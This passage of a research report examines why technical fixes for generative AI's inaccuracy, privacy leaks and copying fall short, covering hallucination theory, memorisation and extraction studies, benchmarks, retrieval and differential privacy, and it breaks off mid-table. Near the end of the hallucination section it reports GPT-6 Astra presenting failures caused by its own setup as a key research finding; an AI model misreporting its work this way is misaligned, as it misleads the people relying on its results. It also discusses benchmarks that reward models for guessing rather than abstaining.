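# The limits of technical fixes for AI's ethical risks, and human review at scale

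## What are technical fixes and human review?

Generative AI systems produce text, images or computer code in response to a request. Most of those that write text use a large language model, a program that learns statistical patterns from a very large body of writing and composes its answer a fragment at a time. These systems sometimes state falsehoods, reveal personal information or reproduce other people's work. In *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI*, Hagendorff (2024) found that hallucination, copyright and leaks of private data were new topics compared with earlier surveys of AI ethics.

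Organisations have two broad ways to limit harm from AI: technical fixes and human review. A technical fix is a change to a model, its data or its surrounding software, intended to reduce a harm without a person judging each output. Human review means that a person examines an AI output or decision and has the power to correct or stop it. Most organisations use both, but it is hard to determine how far each can be relied on.

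### Three risks in one letter

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to draft letters to patients. One draft gives the dose of a blood-pressure drug as 50 milligrams when the doctor said 5. It also includes another patient's name and test results, and it explains high blood pressure with a paragraph copied word for word from a copyrighted textbook.

The wrong dose is an inaccuracy. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) separates factuality errors, which conflict with the world, from faithfulness errors, which conflict with the text or instructions the system was given. The 50 milligrams is a faithfulness error because it differs from what the doctor said. If no doctor would ever prescribe that much, it is also a factuality error. A plausible but false statement from an AI model is called a hallucination. This one is hard to catch because 50 milligrams looks like a real dose.

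The other patient's name is a privacy leak, an output that gives personal information to someone who should not have it. The name could have come from the model's training data or from a patient file that the hospital's software had left accessible to the system, and each source needs a different fix.

The risk with the textbook paragraph is infringement, meaning copying that copyright law does not allow. Matching words alone do not establish infringement, because a licence from the publisher would make the same copying lawful.

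The letter is invented, but its dose error has real counterparts. *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) describes a healthy man in his twenties who was invited to a diabetic eye screening. He had gone to hospital with tonsillitis, but an AI-generated summary in his record reported probable angina and type 2 diabetes, listed drugs with their doses, and placed the hospital on "Care Road" in "Health City". Other errors are much smaller. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* reports that an AI scribe, a tool that listens to a consultation and writes the note, dropped the word "null" from the test result "null demyelination", so the patient was told of nerve damage that the test had not found.

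It remains uncertain how common this is. *Ambient AI in Primary Care*, a survey of 1,003 British general practitioners in August 2025, included 141 who used an AI scribe. Of these, 32% said errors occurred often or always, yet 55% rated the output better than standard notes. Doctors also make mistakes without AI, and Healthwatch England's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) says it is unclear whether scribes lead to more or fewer inaccuracies than clinicians' own notes.

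### Memorisation and extraction

The textbook paragraph, and perhaps the stray name, point to memorisation, which is the storing of specific training data in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Extraction is getting the model to reproduce that data in its output, and a model can store a passage that nobody manages to extract. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) describes memorisation as a fact about the model and extraction as a fact about its outputs.

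Researchers usually infer memorisation from extraction, but not every match counts as evidence. If a user types in the first line of a novel and asks a chatbot to repeat it, a correct answer shows only that the chatbot can copy from the request. A match of only five words may be a coincidence. According to Cooper, the field usually requires a match of at least 50 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text), or about 37 English words.

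In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) measured both quantities for *The Da Vinci Code* in Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in 2024. They gave the model 50 tokens of the novel at a time and computed the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They then did the same with a book by the same author that was published after the model's training data ended. The model could not have memorised that book, apart from quotations of older text, which the researchers removed. They counted a passage of the novel as memorised if its probability exceeded the highest probability for any passage in the later book.

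By that test the model had memorised 68.5% of the novel. A user could reliably obtain only 12.3% of the novel word for word within 100,000 attempts. At a thousand attempts a second, producing one of the passages that barely count as memorised would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

Memorisation can be useful. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) class accurate recall of clinical guidelines as beneficial, since a medical model ought to know them. They found that Meditron-7B, a model with extra medical training, reproduced 30-token runs of guideline text at a rate of 10.48%, against 1.23% for the general model it was built on. The same recall that helps a model give the right dose in a letter may also lead it to copy copyrighted text.

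### Where the technical fixes act

Developers can intervene before, during or after training, or leave the model alone and change the software around it.

| Where the fix acts | What it does | What it could do for the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Developers delete, mask or replace risky material before the model learns from it. | With no patient names in the training records, the model has none to store. |
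| Training method | Developers change which answers the training rewards, or limit how far any one record can shape the model (differential privacy sets such a limit mathematically). | The model leaves the dose blank when it has no firm basis for a number. |
| Retrieval of sources | Software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the request. | The dose comes from the patient's medication list. |
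| Output filters | A separate program scans the finished text and blocks or alters it. | The program stops a name that does not match the addressee, or a long run of words identical to the textbook's. |
| Removal after training | Engineers adjust a finished model so that it no longer reproduces particular material, a technique known as unlearning. | After a complaint from the publisher, the engineers suppress the paragraph. |

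Leaving the dose blank is an instance of abstention, in which a system declines to answer or replies that it does not know.

Several of these fixes need a rule that a program can apply. Raza, Qureshi and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Responsible?*, point out that nobody can curate trillions of tokens of training data by hand. Programs have to do most of the cleaning, and a program can remove only what its rule describes. That rule may leave out sensitive material. In one experiment, Li and colleagues trained models on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System, and the models regenerated 3,192 items of protected health information, a category with a standard definition in American practice. When the researchers read 200 outputs by hand, they found another 98 cases of potentially sensitive material, such as family relationships and treatment details, that a filter built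 on that definition alone would miss.

Later training for another purpose also does not reliably erase what a model has stored, so unlearning has to target the material deliberately. In the same study, up to 87% of the content that models had memorised during general medical training survived further training on new medical tasks.

### Forms of human review

The most demanding form of human review is checking every output before release. NHS England's *Using AI enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, last edited in May 2026, requires staff to check each AI-written note or letter before adding anything to a patient's record. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots nearly always had to edit AI-drafted replies before sending them, and that the measured time savings were inconsistent. *What do clinicians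 edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that clinicians' corrections to AI-drafted notes include names, medication doses and test details.

Requiring human review also does not guarantee that corrections reach the record. In the diabetes case, a staff member had noticed the errors and begun to fix them. An NHS representative told Nolan that the person was then distracted and saved the original version.

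Reviewing only flagged outputs takes less staff time than reviewing all of them. A program or a simple rule picks out doubtful cases, such as letters in which the dose differs from the medication list, and a person reads those. Triage, a term from emergency medicine, means deciding which outputs go to a person and which the organisation accepts automatically. Reviewers can catch errors only in the letters that are flagged, because no one reads the rest.

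Random sampling shows whether a system is getting better or worse, but it gives little protection to people whose cases aren't checked. If a hospital checks 200 of its 10,000 letters and finds eight faulty ones, it can estimate that about 400 are faulty overall, but it has corrected only eight.

Appeals come after the fact, when the affected person objects. *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) reports on a patient who found that an AI scribe had made up a claim of drug use in a medical letter. Another patient, a healthcare professional, told Healthwatch England that they had spotted a misdiagnosis in an AI summary and eventually had it corrected. Appeals draw on knowledge that only the affected person has, but they help only those who see the document and understand it.

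### Prevalence, sensitivity and specificity

Three quantities describe how well a check works, whether a person or a program does it. Prevalence is the share of outputs that contain the problem. *What's Going On With Me*, a study in which GPT-4 turned hospital discharge letters into letters for patients, found 31 medically incorrect sentences among 860, a prevalence of 3.6%. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so the figure is weak evidence about current models.

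Sensitivity is the share of problem outputs that a checker flags, and specificity is the share of sound outputs that it lets through. If 40 of 1,000 letters contain a wrong dose, a checker with a sensitivity of 75% flags 30 of the 40 and misses ten. With a specificity of 95%, it passes 912 of the 960 sound letters and wrongly flags 48. So 30 of its 78 flags, or 38%, are correct.

Now suppose a technical fix cuts the wrong doses from 40 to four. The same checker catches three of them and wrongly flags about 50 correct letters. Patients are much better off, because one bad letter goes out instead of ten. But the reviewer's job has become stranger, now that only about 6% of the flags are real.

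The need for specificity is also why memorisation researchers insist on long matches. Cooper and colleagues tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on Wikipedia passages. It reproduced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.54% of passages from its training data and for about 1.84% of passages from after its training. As a test for memorisation, a ten-token match therefore has a specificity of about 98%, but its false-alarm rate is still roughly a quarter of its apparent success rate. With 50 tokens, the model matched 0.74% of the training passages and 0.04% of the later ones.

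### The claim to test

In *Ethical and practical challenges of generative AI in healthcare and proposed solutions*, Tung, Hasnaeen and Zhao (2025) reviewed 54 articles and concluded that technical fixes are insufficient without governance, legal guidelines and professional education. The review synthesizes other researchers' arguments and findings, but does not measure how much the fixes achieve. Direct measurements are scarce for some risks. Raza and colleagues found many benchmarks for bias and toxicity but few for privacy or content provenance.

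Whether an output is true, private or lawful often depends on facts outside the system, which work on the system alone cannot supply. The right dose depends on what the doctor decided. Whether a disclosure breaches privacy depends on who receives it and in what setting the patient shared the information. A sentence about contraception may be proper in a reply to a teenager but a breach in a reply to her father. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* includes a test in which GPT-4 answered messages about patients aged 12 to 17, some written by a proxy such as a parent. The model recognised the proxy as the writer 76% of the time, and it disclosed unsolicited confidential information in fewer than 1% of cases. For the textbook paragraph, the copyright test is whether the two works are "substantially similar", which *The Files are in the Computer* (2024) describes as a detailed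 question of fact that can only be answered in a specific case.

The word "often" is needed because some outputs can be checked without outside facts. A program can check a sum, for example. Software can also retrieve outside facts, such as the medication list, and the claim then applies only to facts that no document records. Nor does the claim prove that human review works. A reviewer who was not in the consulting room may have no more information about the agreed dose than the software has, and people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking.

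Much of the dispute is about whether a harm cannot be eliminated or cannot be made rare, two claims that are easily confused. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for some possible standard of correct answers, every language model, whatever its design or training, will answer infinitely many inputs wrongly. It also proves that, with enough good training data and a suitable algorithm, the probability of meeting such an input can be made as close to zero as one likes. Both results can hold because an infinite set of inputs may rarely come up in practice. There are infinitely many possible questions more than a million words long, for example, but almost nobody asks one. The second result does not show that anyone has enough data to achieve this.

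Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, reject the claim that hallucination is inevitable on simpler grounds. A system that answers only a fixed list of questions and calculator problems, and replies "I don't know" to everything else, never hallucinates, though it can't do tasks such as writing letters. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) extends this point to a system that always abstains. Such a system makes no false statements, so the important measure is how many questions a system can answer correctly without making any.

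An argument for human review is therefore weak if it rests only on the claim that errors are inevitable. It must also include an error rate and a volume. If one letter in 10,000 is faulty, a clinic that sends 10,000 letters a year will send about one faulty letter a year, and a health service that sends ten million will send about 1,000.

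## Why do AI systems still state falsehoods?

In May 2025 Adam Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, a language model with about 600 billion parameters, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

The model gave three different dates, which suggests that it had not learned the birthday, yet it answered each time, against an explicit instruction. Kalai and his co-authors trace the missing fact to pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a vast body of text, producing a base model. They trace the guessing to post-training, in which developers adjust the base model's behaviour, often to reduce falsehoods.

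### The Is-It-Valid test

The proof about pretraining compares writing statements with judging whether they are true. A model that writes only true statements has to favour true candidates over false ones, so in effect it has to tell them apart. Writing without error is therefore at least as hard as judging.

Kalai and colleagues define a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its examples are valid statements from the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random from all the plausible errors. The test-taker labels each example as valid or not. In their proof, they assume that the training text contains no errors, which favours the model. Real text contains many, which would probably raise the error rate.

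Any language model can take this test, because it gives every statement a probability. The rule is to label a statement valid if its probability is above a cutoff, which is one divided by the number of possible errors. The model's rate of error when it writes then obeys this bound:

err ≥ 2·err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The vertical bars mean "the number of items in". The table explains each symbol and applies it to the simplest case, one person whose birthday never appears in the training text. This case leaves out leap years and the answer "I don't know".

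| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the unknown birthday |
|---|---|---|
| err | The probability that the base model writes an error | 364/365 |
| err_iiv | The share of Is-It-Valid examples that the model labels wrongly | 1/2 |
| V | The set of valid statements | The one correct date |
| E | The set of plausible errors | The 364 wrong dates |
| δ (delta) | The model's miscalibration at the cutoff | 0 |

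With no information about the right date, the model gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the cutoff of 1/364, so when the model is used to classify dates, it rejects all of them, including the right one. It therefore mislabels half of the examples: all of the valid ones and none of the errors. This gives a bound of 2 × 1/2 − 1/364 − 0, or 99.73%. The model's actual error rate, 364/365, is also 99.73%.

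δ covers all the statements that the model rates above the cutoff. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives them and their total probability in the training text. Calculating it is like checking whether it rained about as often as a forecaster predicted on the days with a high forecast chance of rain. In the birthday case no date clears the cutoff, so both totals are zero, and so is δ.

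The bound comes from tracking where the model places probability. When the model is used as a classifier and accepts some errors, each of those errors has a probability above the cutoff, so the model generates them at least as often as it accepts errors in the test. If it rejects valid statements that make up much of the training text, its total probability below the cutoff must be at least those statements' share of the text, minus the gap δ. Valid statements below the cutoff can account for only a little of that probability, at most |V|/|E| in total, so the rest falls on errors. The bound includes a factor of two because the error rate on each half of the test has a weight of one half in err_iiv.

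Pretraining tends to make δ small. The standard training objective rewards a model for giving high probability to the text it sees. If the model put too much or too little probability on the statements above the cutoff, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve its result, so training would keep correcting the error. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that the GPT-4 base model's confidence matched its accuracy well on multiple-choice questions. The match was worse after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards preferred answers.

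The theorem implies that a model that never errs must have a large δ. Developers are free to produce such a model after pretraining, so the theorem doesn't mean that every finished product must make errors.

### Facts that appear only once

Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because the training text repeats it. They are more likely to be wrong about people whose birthday appears only once, perhaps in an obituary, or not at all. Kalai and colleagues show that the birthdays that appear once can be used to estimate how many are missing. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

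The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a naturalist has recorded 1,000 birds, and 200 of them belong to species she has seen only once, those single sightings suggest that new species are still turning up. About a fifth of the next birds she sees will probably belong to species not yet on her list. Similarly, if a fifth of the birthdays in a model's training text appear only once, about a fifth of birthday questions will concern people whose birthday the model has never read. A base model that imitates confident text will still give a date for these people, which will nearly always be wrong.

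The 20% is therefore an estimate of the share of facts missing from the data. The model may still correctly recall facts that appear in the data only once.

The figure of "at least about 20%" also applies only to very large training sets. The exact theorem subtracts δ and two corrections from it, the larger of which is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. If δ is zero, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% with a million examples and about 18% with 100 million. The paper also describes an efficient, calibrated method whose error rate is close to 20%, so the guaranteed minimum can't be raised much.

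All of this applies to arbitrary facts, where no pattern connects the question with the answer. Some errors have a different cause. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 wrongly answered two or three in ten separate trials. It reads the word as the fragments D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes the letters harder to count. DeepSeek-R1, a model from the same company that writes out its reasoning, spells the word letter by letter and counts reliably. A better model solves the counting problem, but reasoning cannot work out an arbitrary fact such as Kalai's birthday from his name.

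### Why further training leaves the guessing in place

Post-training could fix the birthday error by teaching the model to say it does not know. But developers have a reason to limit this training, because they compare their models on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), and most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an admission of not knowing.

If a benchmark gives one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong answer or an abstention, a model that is 10% sure of a date can expect 0.1 points for naming it and zero for abstaining. Abstaining never has the highest expected score, whatever the model believes. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. The tenth, WildBench, rates answers on a scale from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still rank below a passable answer that contains a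 falsehood. They argue that adding a few special tests for hallucination will not change much while all the main scores still reward guessing.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes stating a confidence target, t, in the instructions for each question. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns none, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. Answering then raises the model's expected score only if its confidence is above t.

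A model that is 80% sure of its answer should answer when the target is 75% and abstain when it is 90%. At 75%, the penalty for a wrong answer is three points (the paper prints two, which does not fit its own formula), so answering gains an average of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 90%, the penalty is nine points, so answering loses an average of one point.

This argument about incentives shows that guessing improves a model's score under the usual scoring, so developers have probably trained models to guess without meaning to. It does not measure how much of the guessing in today's models comes from that training.

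### Proofs that error is inevitable, and the replies

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make a stronger claim in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, that no system of any kind can avoid error. Their proof uses diagonalisation, a technique from the theory of computation. They number all possible questions and all the systems on some list, then construct an answer key. The key's answer to question 1 is one that system 1 does not give, its answer to question 2 is one that neither system 1 nor system 2 gives, and so on. System 5 is therefore wrong on question 5 and every later question, and every other system on the list is likewise wrong from its own number onwards.

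The proof is sound, but it has little bearing on questions about medicine or geography. Its answer key is built only to make the listed systems fail and is not tied to the truth about any subject. The proof also counts "I don't know" as wrong wherever the key gives a different answer. Even a system that always abstains fails by this definition, so the argument does not apply to hallucination in the ordinary sense.

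Suzuki and colleagues reply that such errors can be made as rare as one likes. However long the list of possible questions, nearly all of the probability must fall on a finite number of them, so a system needs to handle only those to be right 99.9% of the time. This assumes that future questions will resemble those in the training data.

According to the open-world argument, a model can state falsehoods because the text it has read doesn't settle every fact. Two worlds could agree on everything in that text and differ in a single fact, such as whether a doctor changed a prescription this morning. The model would give the same answer in both worlds, so it would be wrong in one of them. More training on old text would not help, because that text is the same in both.

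A related problem arises when only the user knows the missing fact. Kalai and colleagues give the example of someone who asks about phones, meaning landlines, and gets an answer about mobiles. Their theory excludes such cases because nobody could judge the answer from the question alone.

The results differ a good deal in which systems they cover.

| Result | Systems it covers | What it leaves open |
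|---|---|---|
| The Is-It-Valid bound (Kalai and colleagues) | Any model that gives probabilities to text, whatever its architecture. It forces errors only where δ is small, as it usually is in base models. | Models that have lost their calibration in post-training |
| The scoring argument (Kalai and colleagues) | Any system, with or without search, that developers tune for right-or-wrong scores | Systems tuned for scores that penalise errors |
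| The answer-key proof (Xu and colleagues) | Every system on a list that a computer program can generate, including models joined to a fixed database | How often real questions trigger the errors |
| The open-world argument | Any system that commits itself to an answer without information that separates the two worlds | Systems that abstain or look up the deciding fact |
| The negligible-rate theorem (Suzuki and colleagues) | Systems with a suitable algorithm and enough good data | Whether anyone has enough data |

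None of these results gives an error rate for a model that people use now. That takes measurement.

### How accuracy and abstention trade off

The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis launched the current version of its benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, in October 2026. It tests recall of facts in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for declining to answer. This is equivalent to the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues with a confidence target of 50%.

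The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of all responses that were not correct (wrong answers, partial answers and questions not attempted). The rate covers only the questions a model did not answer correctly, though it is easy to misread as the share of all its answers that are false.

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at its maximum setting, has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. The difference is the share of questions it answered wrongly, about 12%. It declined or partly answered the remaining 9% or so. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, is therefore about 12 in 21, or 57%, though because the published figures are rounded, it could be anywhere between 51% and 63%.

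Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Its net score is below the third-best score of 64. Together, these figures imply an accuracy of at most about 66%. The comparison below uses 60% as an illustrative figure.

| Out of 1,000 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon, if its accuracy is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 790 | 600 |
| Wrong | 120 | 16 |
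| Declined or partly answered | 90 | 384 |
| Hallucination rate | 57% | 4% |
| Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong answers | 13% | 3% |

On these numbers, Fable gives 190 more correct answers than Gemini, but also 104 more false ones. If a false answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, Fable is the better choice, by 670 points to 584. Gemini overtakes it once a false answer does more than about 1.8 times as much harm as a correct one does good. With a penalty of three points per false answer, Gemini leads by 552 to 430. A hospital that wants drug doses and a novelist who wants period detail could reasonably choose different models. The calculation assumes that each model's behaviour stays the same, but Fable might abstain more often if its instructions stated the higher penalty.

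The hallucination rate can also rise as a model improves. Suppose an update enabled Fable to correctly answer 60 of the 90 questions that it now declines or half answers. It would still state 120 falsehoods, but its rate would rise from 57% to 80%. A model can have a low rate with very little knowledge. The third-lowest rate on the list, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, which is small enough to run on a phone.

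For the new version, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models. The remaining questions are harder than average, so the 12% doesn't measure how often models state falsehoods in everyday use. The scores do not seem to be inflated by models having seen the test, since results on the published and secret questions differed by an average of only 0.2 points across 86 models.

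### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

Retrieval lets a model read a fact instead of recalling it. If software finds Kalai's birthday on a web page and adds the page to the request, it no longer matters how often the date appeared in the training data. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which search reduced hallucinations. Retrieval also answers the open-world argument whenever some document records the fact that separates the two worlds. For example, a system that can open this morning's record can look up this morning's prescription.

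If the search finds nothing, the model has no more information than before, and right-or-wrong scoring still favours a guess. This may be the most awkward failure for users, because an answer from a system with search looks researched even when the search failed.

Outdated sources cause a different kind of error. If a medication list still shows a patient's old dose, an AI system that copies it into a letter to the patient will state the wrong dose. Comparing the letter with the list would not reveal the error, because the two match. Only someone who knows the dose has changed could catch it. The same is true when the source was wrong from the start.

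AI systems also misread material they are given. The AI scribe dropped the word "null" from a test result even though the word had been spoken, and GPT-4 put medical errors into letters for patients even though it had each patient's discharge letter to work from. Kalai and his co-authors note that search may do little to prevent errors like these, in which the output conflicts with material already in the request, or calculation mistakes such as the miscounted Ds.

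Benchmarks have begun to test for this directly. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, which Artificial Analysis built with the legal software company Harvey, sets 120 tasks from 24 areas of legal practice and supplies the source documents. Three judges grade each piece of work and check it against those documents. Work that meets every other criterion gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, such as an invented court citation. This removes the reward for padding sound work with made-up detail. However, false work still scores no worse than work that is never submitted, so the rule is milder than the penalties Kalai and colleagues propose.

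### Single tries and consistent answers

A model may answer a question correctly once and get it wrong the next time. DeepSeek-V3 switched between two and three when it counted the same Ds, and a test that asks each question only once would not reveal this inconsistency.

Suppose a model always gets 80 out of 100 questions right, and gets each of the other 20 right three times in four. On a single run it will score about 95. If a question counts only when the model answers it correctly five times in a row, it will score about 85. One clean run over a set of sample questions is therefore weak evidence that a system is reliable enough to adopt.

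### Whole pieces of work

Most office work involves longer tasks than answering a question, and a falsehood can enter at any step. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the first round, held in October 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and planning experiments. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and roughly the background information a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

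*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. It adds that Epoch would have rejected every piece of their work, or sent it back for revision, if an employee had submitted it. The models may have met mainly the easier criteria, so the 65% does not mean that about two-thirds of the work is ready for automation. They did better on well-defined jobs such as coding and data analysis than on jobs that require judgement.

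The next generation of models also fell short. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch's own index of AI capabilities, on real Epoch tasks. None met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

This is a demanding test by a single organisation, and the October round had only 11 tasks. Many of the failures were also not falsehoods. For example, when Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic in Epoch's style, it produced a cluttered chart. This fits the view of Mollick (2026) in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He used Fable 5.2 before its release and judges that it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but that these weak spots are no longer simple errors or hallucinations.

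Mollick may be right about simple errors in everyday use, although the same model still answers about one in eight of the AA-Omniscience questions wrongly. One of the October failures was a less simple falsehood. GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the limit on their output length so low that 22% of the runs could not return any answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The failed runs were real, and no outside source would have contradicted the finding. Hong and colleagues had to look at how Astra had set up the experiment to see that the finding was false.

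## Why do privacy protections still leave leaks?

Making a model more accurate can reduce the harm from false statements, but it does not protect privacy, because a leaked phone number does the most harm when it is correct. A model that recalls its training data more exactly may leak more of it.

Data cleaning, differential privacy, output filters and unlearning can all keep a model from revealing some of the personal information in its training data. Each leaves some leaks, and none covers data that an assistant reads while it works, such as its user's email.

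### Cleaning the training data

A model memorises a passage more easily if the training data repeats it, so developers remove repeated passages, a step known as deduplication. *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues, who trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on a web collection, with and without its duplicates. When the models wrote without a prompt, those trained on the deduplicated text produced about a tenth as much memorised text. When prompted, however, even these models completed some passages exactly, and they were more likely to do so if the original collection had repeated the passage, which suggests that deduplication had missed some copies.

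Many deduplication programs look for exact matches of 50 tokens or more, so small edits can defeat them. In *Mosaic Memory*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) planted 100-token sequences in books, trained a model on the books, and tried to tell the planted sequences from ones the model had never seen. On a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means no mistakes, the score was 0.59 when a sequence appeared once, 0.90 when it appeared ten times, and 0.87 when the ten copies differed by four tokens. Four evenly spread changes were enough to escape a 50-token matcher, so the copies that deduplication misses can make a sequence nearly as easy to identify as training data as the copies it removes. In the Pile, a public training collection, almost 30% of duplicated sequences also had a near-copy of this kind.

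A private fact can also recur in different words. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted made-up biographies into the training text of new models. When they paraphrased each biography instead of repeating it exactly, the models still revealed the personal details. An attacker who had only a person's name did better against the larger model trained on paraphrases than against the one trained on exact copies, at least for biographies that appeared many times.

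Scrubbing programs search the training text for identifiers, such as names and phone numbers, and delete or mask them. Engineers usually report a program's recall, which is the share of identifiers it finds. If the text contains a million identifiers, a program with 99% recall leaves 10,000 of them in place.

An average can also hide large differences between kinds of identifier. In *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026), scrubbing worked better on email addresses, which have a fixed format, but left nearly half of all location mentions unmasked. If 50,000 of the million identifiers were locations, about 25,000 of those would remain. The program also masked some medication quantities because they looked like dates of birth. A hospital that scrubs its records this way could leave some patients' addresses in the training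 data and delete doses the model was supposed to learn.

Only some of the identifiers that privacy protections miss will leak. In *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a model with 13 billion parameters the 100 tokens that came before an email address or phone number in its training data. The model completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. At those rates, an attacker who already had the preceding text could recover about 108 of 10,000 missed email addresses, or 23 of 10,000 missed phone numbers.

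Even these successes were mostly guesses rather than memory. They were concentrated in cases where the prompt gave away most of the answer, such as when it included the name from which an email address was built, or a phone number one digit away from the fax number. When the prompt held few such clues, recovery fell almost to zero. Earlier studies may therefore have counted many good guesses as leaks. A correct guess still discloses someone's address, but deleting the address from the training data would not have prevented it.

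Personal details are easier to extract from a model when its training data repeats them. Wei and colleagues found that when 100 billion tokens of training text included 16 copies of a biography, an attacker who already knew most of the details could recover a missing one with close to 100% accuracy. The same number of copies had a weaker effect in 500 billion tokens. The low rates that Luo and colleagues found are therefore much less reassuring for an address that appears on every page of a company's site than for one that appears once on the web.

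### Differential privacy

Cleaning works only on material that a program can recognise as private. Differentially private training avoids this problem by limiting the influence of every record, whatever it contains. The guarantee is:

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S] + δ

M is the training method, which includes some randomness. D and D′ are two sets of training data that differ in a single record. S is any set of possible results, such as all the trained models that would complete "Maria's phone number is" correctly. The formula limits how much more likely such a result can be with Maria's record than without it. A smaller ε (epsilon) means a stricter limit, and δ (delta) is a tiny extra allowance.

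Suppose training without Maria's record has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a model that outputs her number by luck. If ε is 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so including her record can raise that chance to at most about 2.7 in a million, ignoring δ.

If ten records contain her number, removing it takes ten steps, and each step can change the probability by a factor of up to 2.7. Together, the ten steps can change it by a factor of up to e^10, or about 22,000. The probability could then be as high as 2.2%, so the guarantee protects her much less even though ε is still 1.

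These factors are upper limits, and the real leak may be far smaller. Researchers can audit a private method by attacking it and calculating the smallest ε consistent with the attack's success. In *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026), the guarantee was ε = 1 and the highest audited value was 0.131, which corresponds to a factor of 1.14. A better attack might reveal a larger leak, so the true value lies between 0.131 and 1.

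To achieve the guarantee, the training program calculates how each example would change the model's weights and shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size. It then combines the changes from a large batch of examples and adds random noise. The noise usually hides a detail from one example but not a pattern that thousands of examples share.

Google used this method for VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model it released in September 2025. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025), gives an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The researchers prompted the model with the beginnings of about a million training passages and detected no memorisation, but every earlier Gemma model they compared had memorised some text.

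In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi tested VaultGemma on harder passages, using 14,460 sequences that occur at least five times in the Pile. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly. Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained on similar data without differential privacy, completed 10.9%, and Llama 3.2 1B, which is about VaultGemma's size, completed 10.7%. Private training therefore cut memorisation of repeated text by about 30%.

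The two tests are compatible. Most of Google's million passages probably appeared only once, and the guarantee is strong for those. With ε at 2, five copies of a passage raise the allowed factor to e^10, or about 22,000, the same as before. Google also sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy as a separate unit, which allows a factor of up to about 1.2 million.

Diwan and colleagues also prompted VaultGemma for contact details using common first names, and two of 200 replies matched real people. This is weaker evidence because they could not check whether those details were in the training data, and because six templates and ten names allow at most 60 different prompts.

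### Record, person or secret

The guarantee covers whatever counts as one record, and somebody has to decide what that is. The choice is easy in a hospital database with one row per patient, because each row holds one person's data. It is harder with ordinary text, which doesn't divide as neatly into records.

*What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) gives the example of Alice, who tells Bob in a message that she is getting divorced. Bob writes back to ask about custody of the children, and later mentions the divorce to Charlie. What a guarantee does for Alice depends on the unit it protects:

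| Protected unit | What the guarantee limits | What remains |
|---|---|---|
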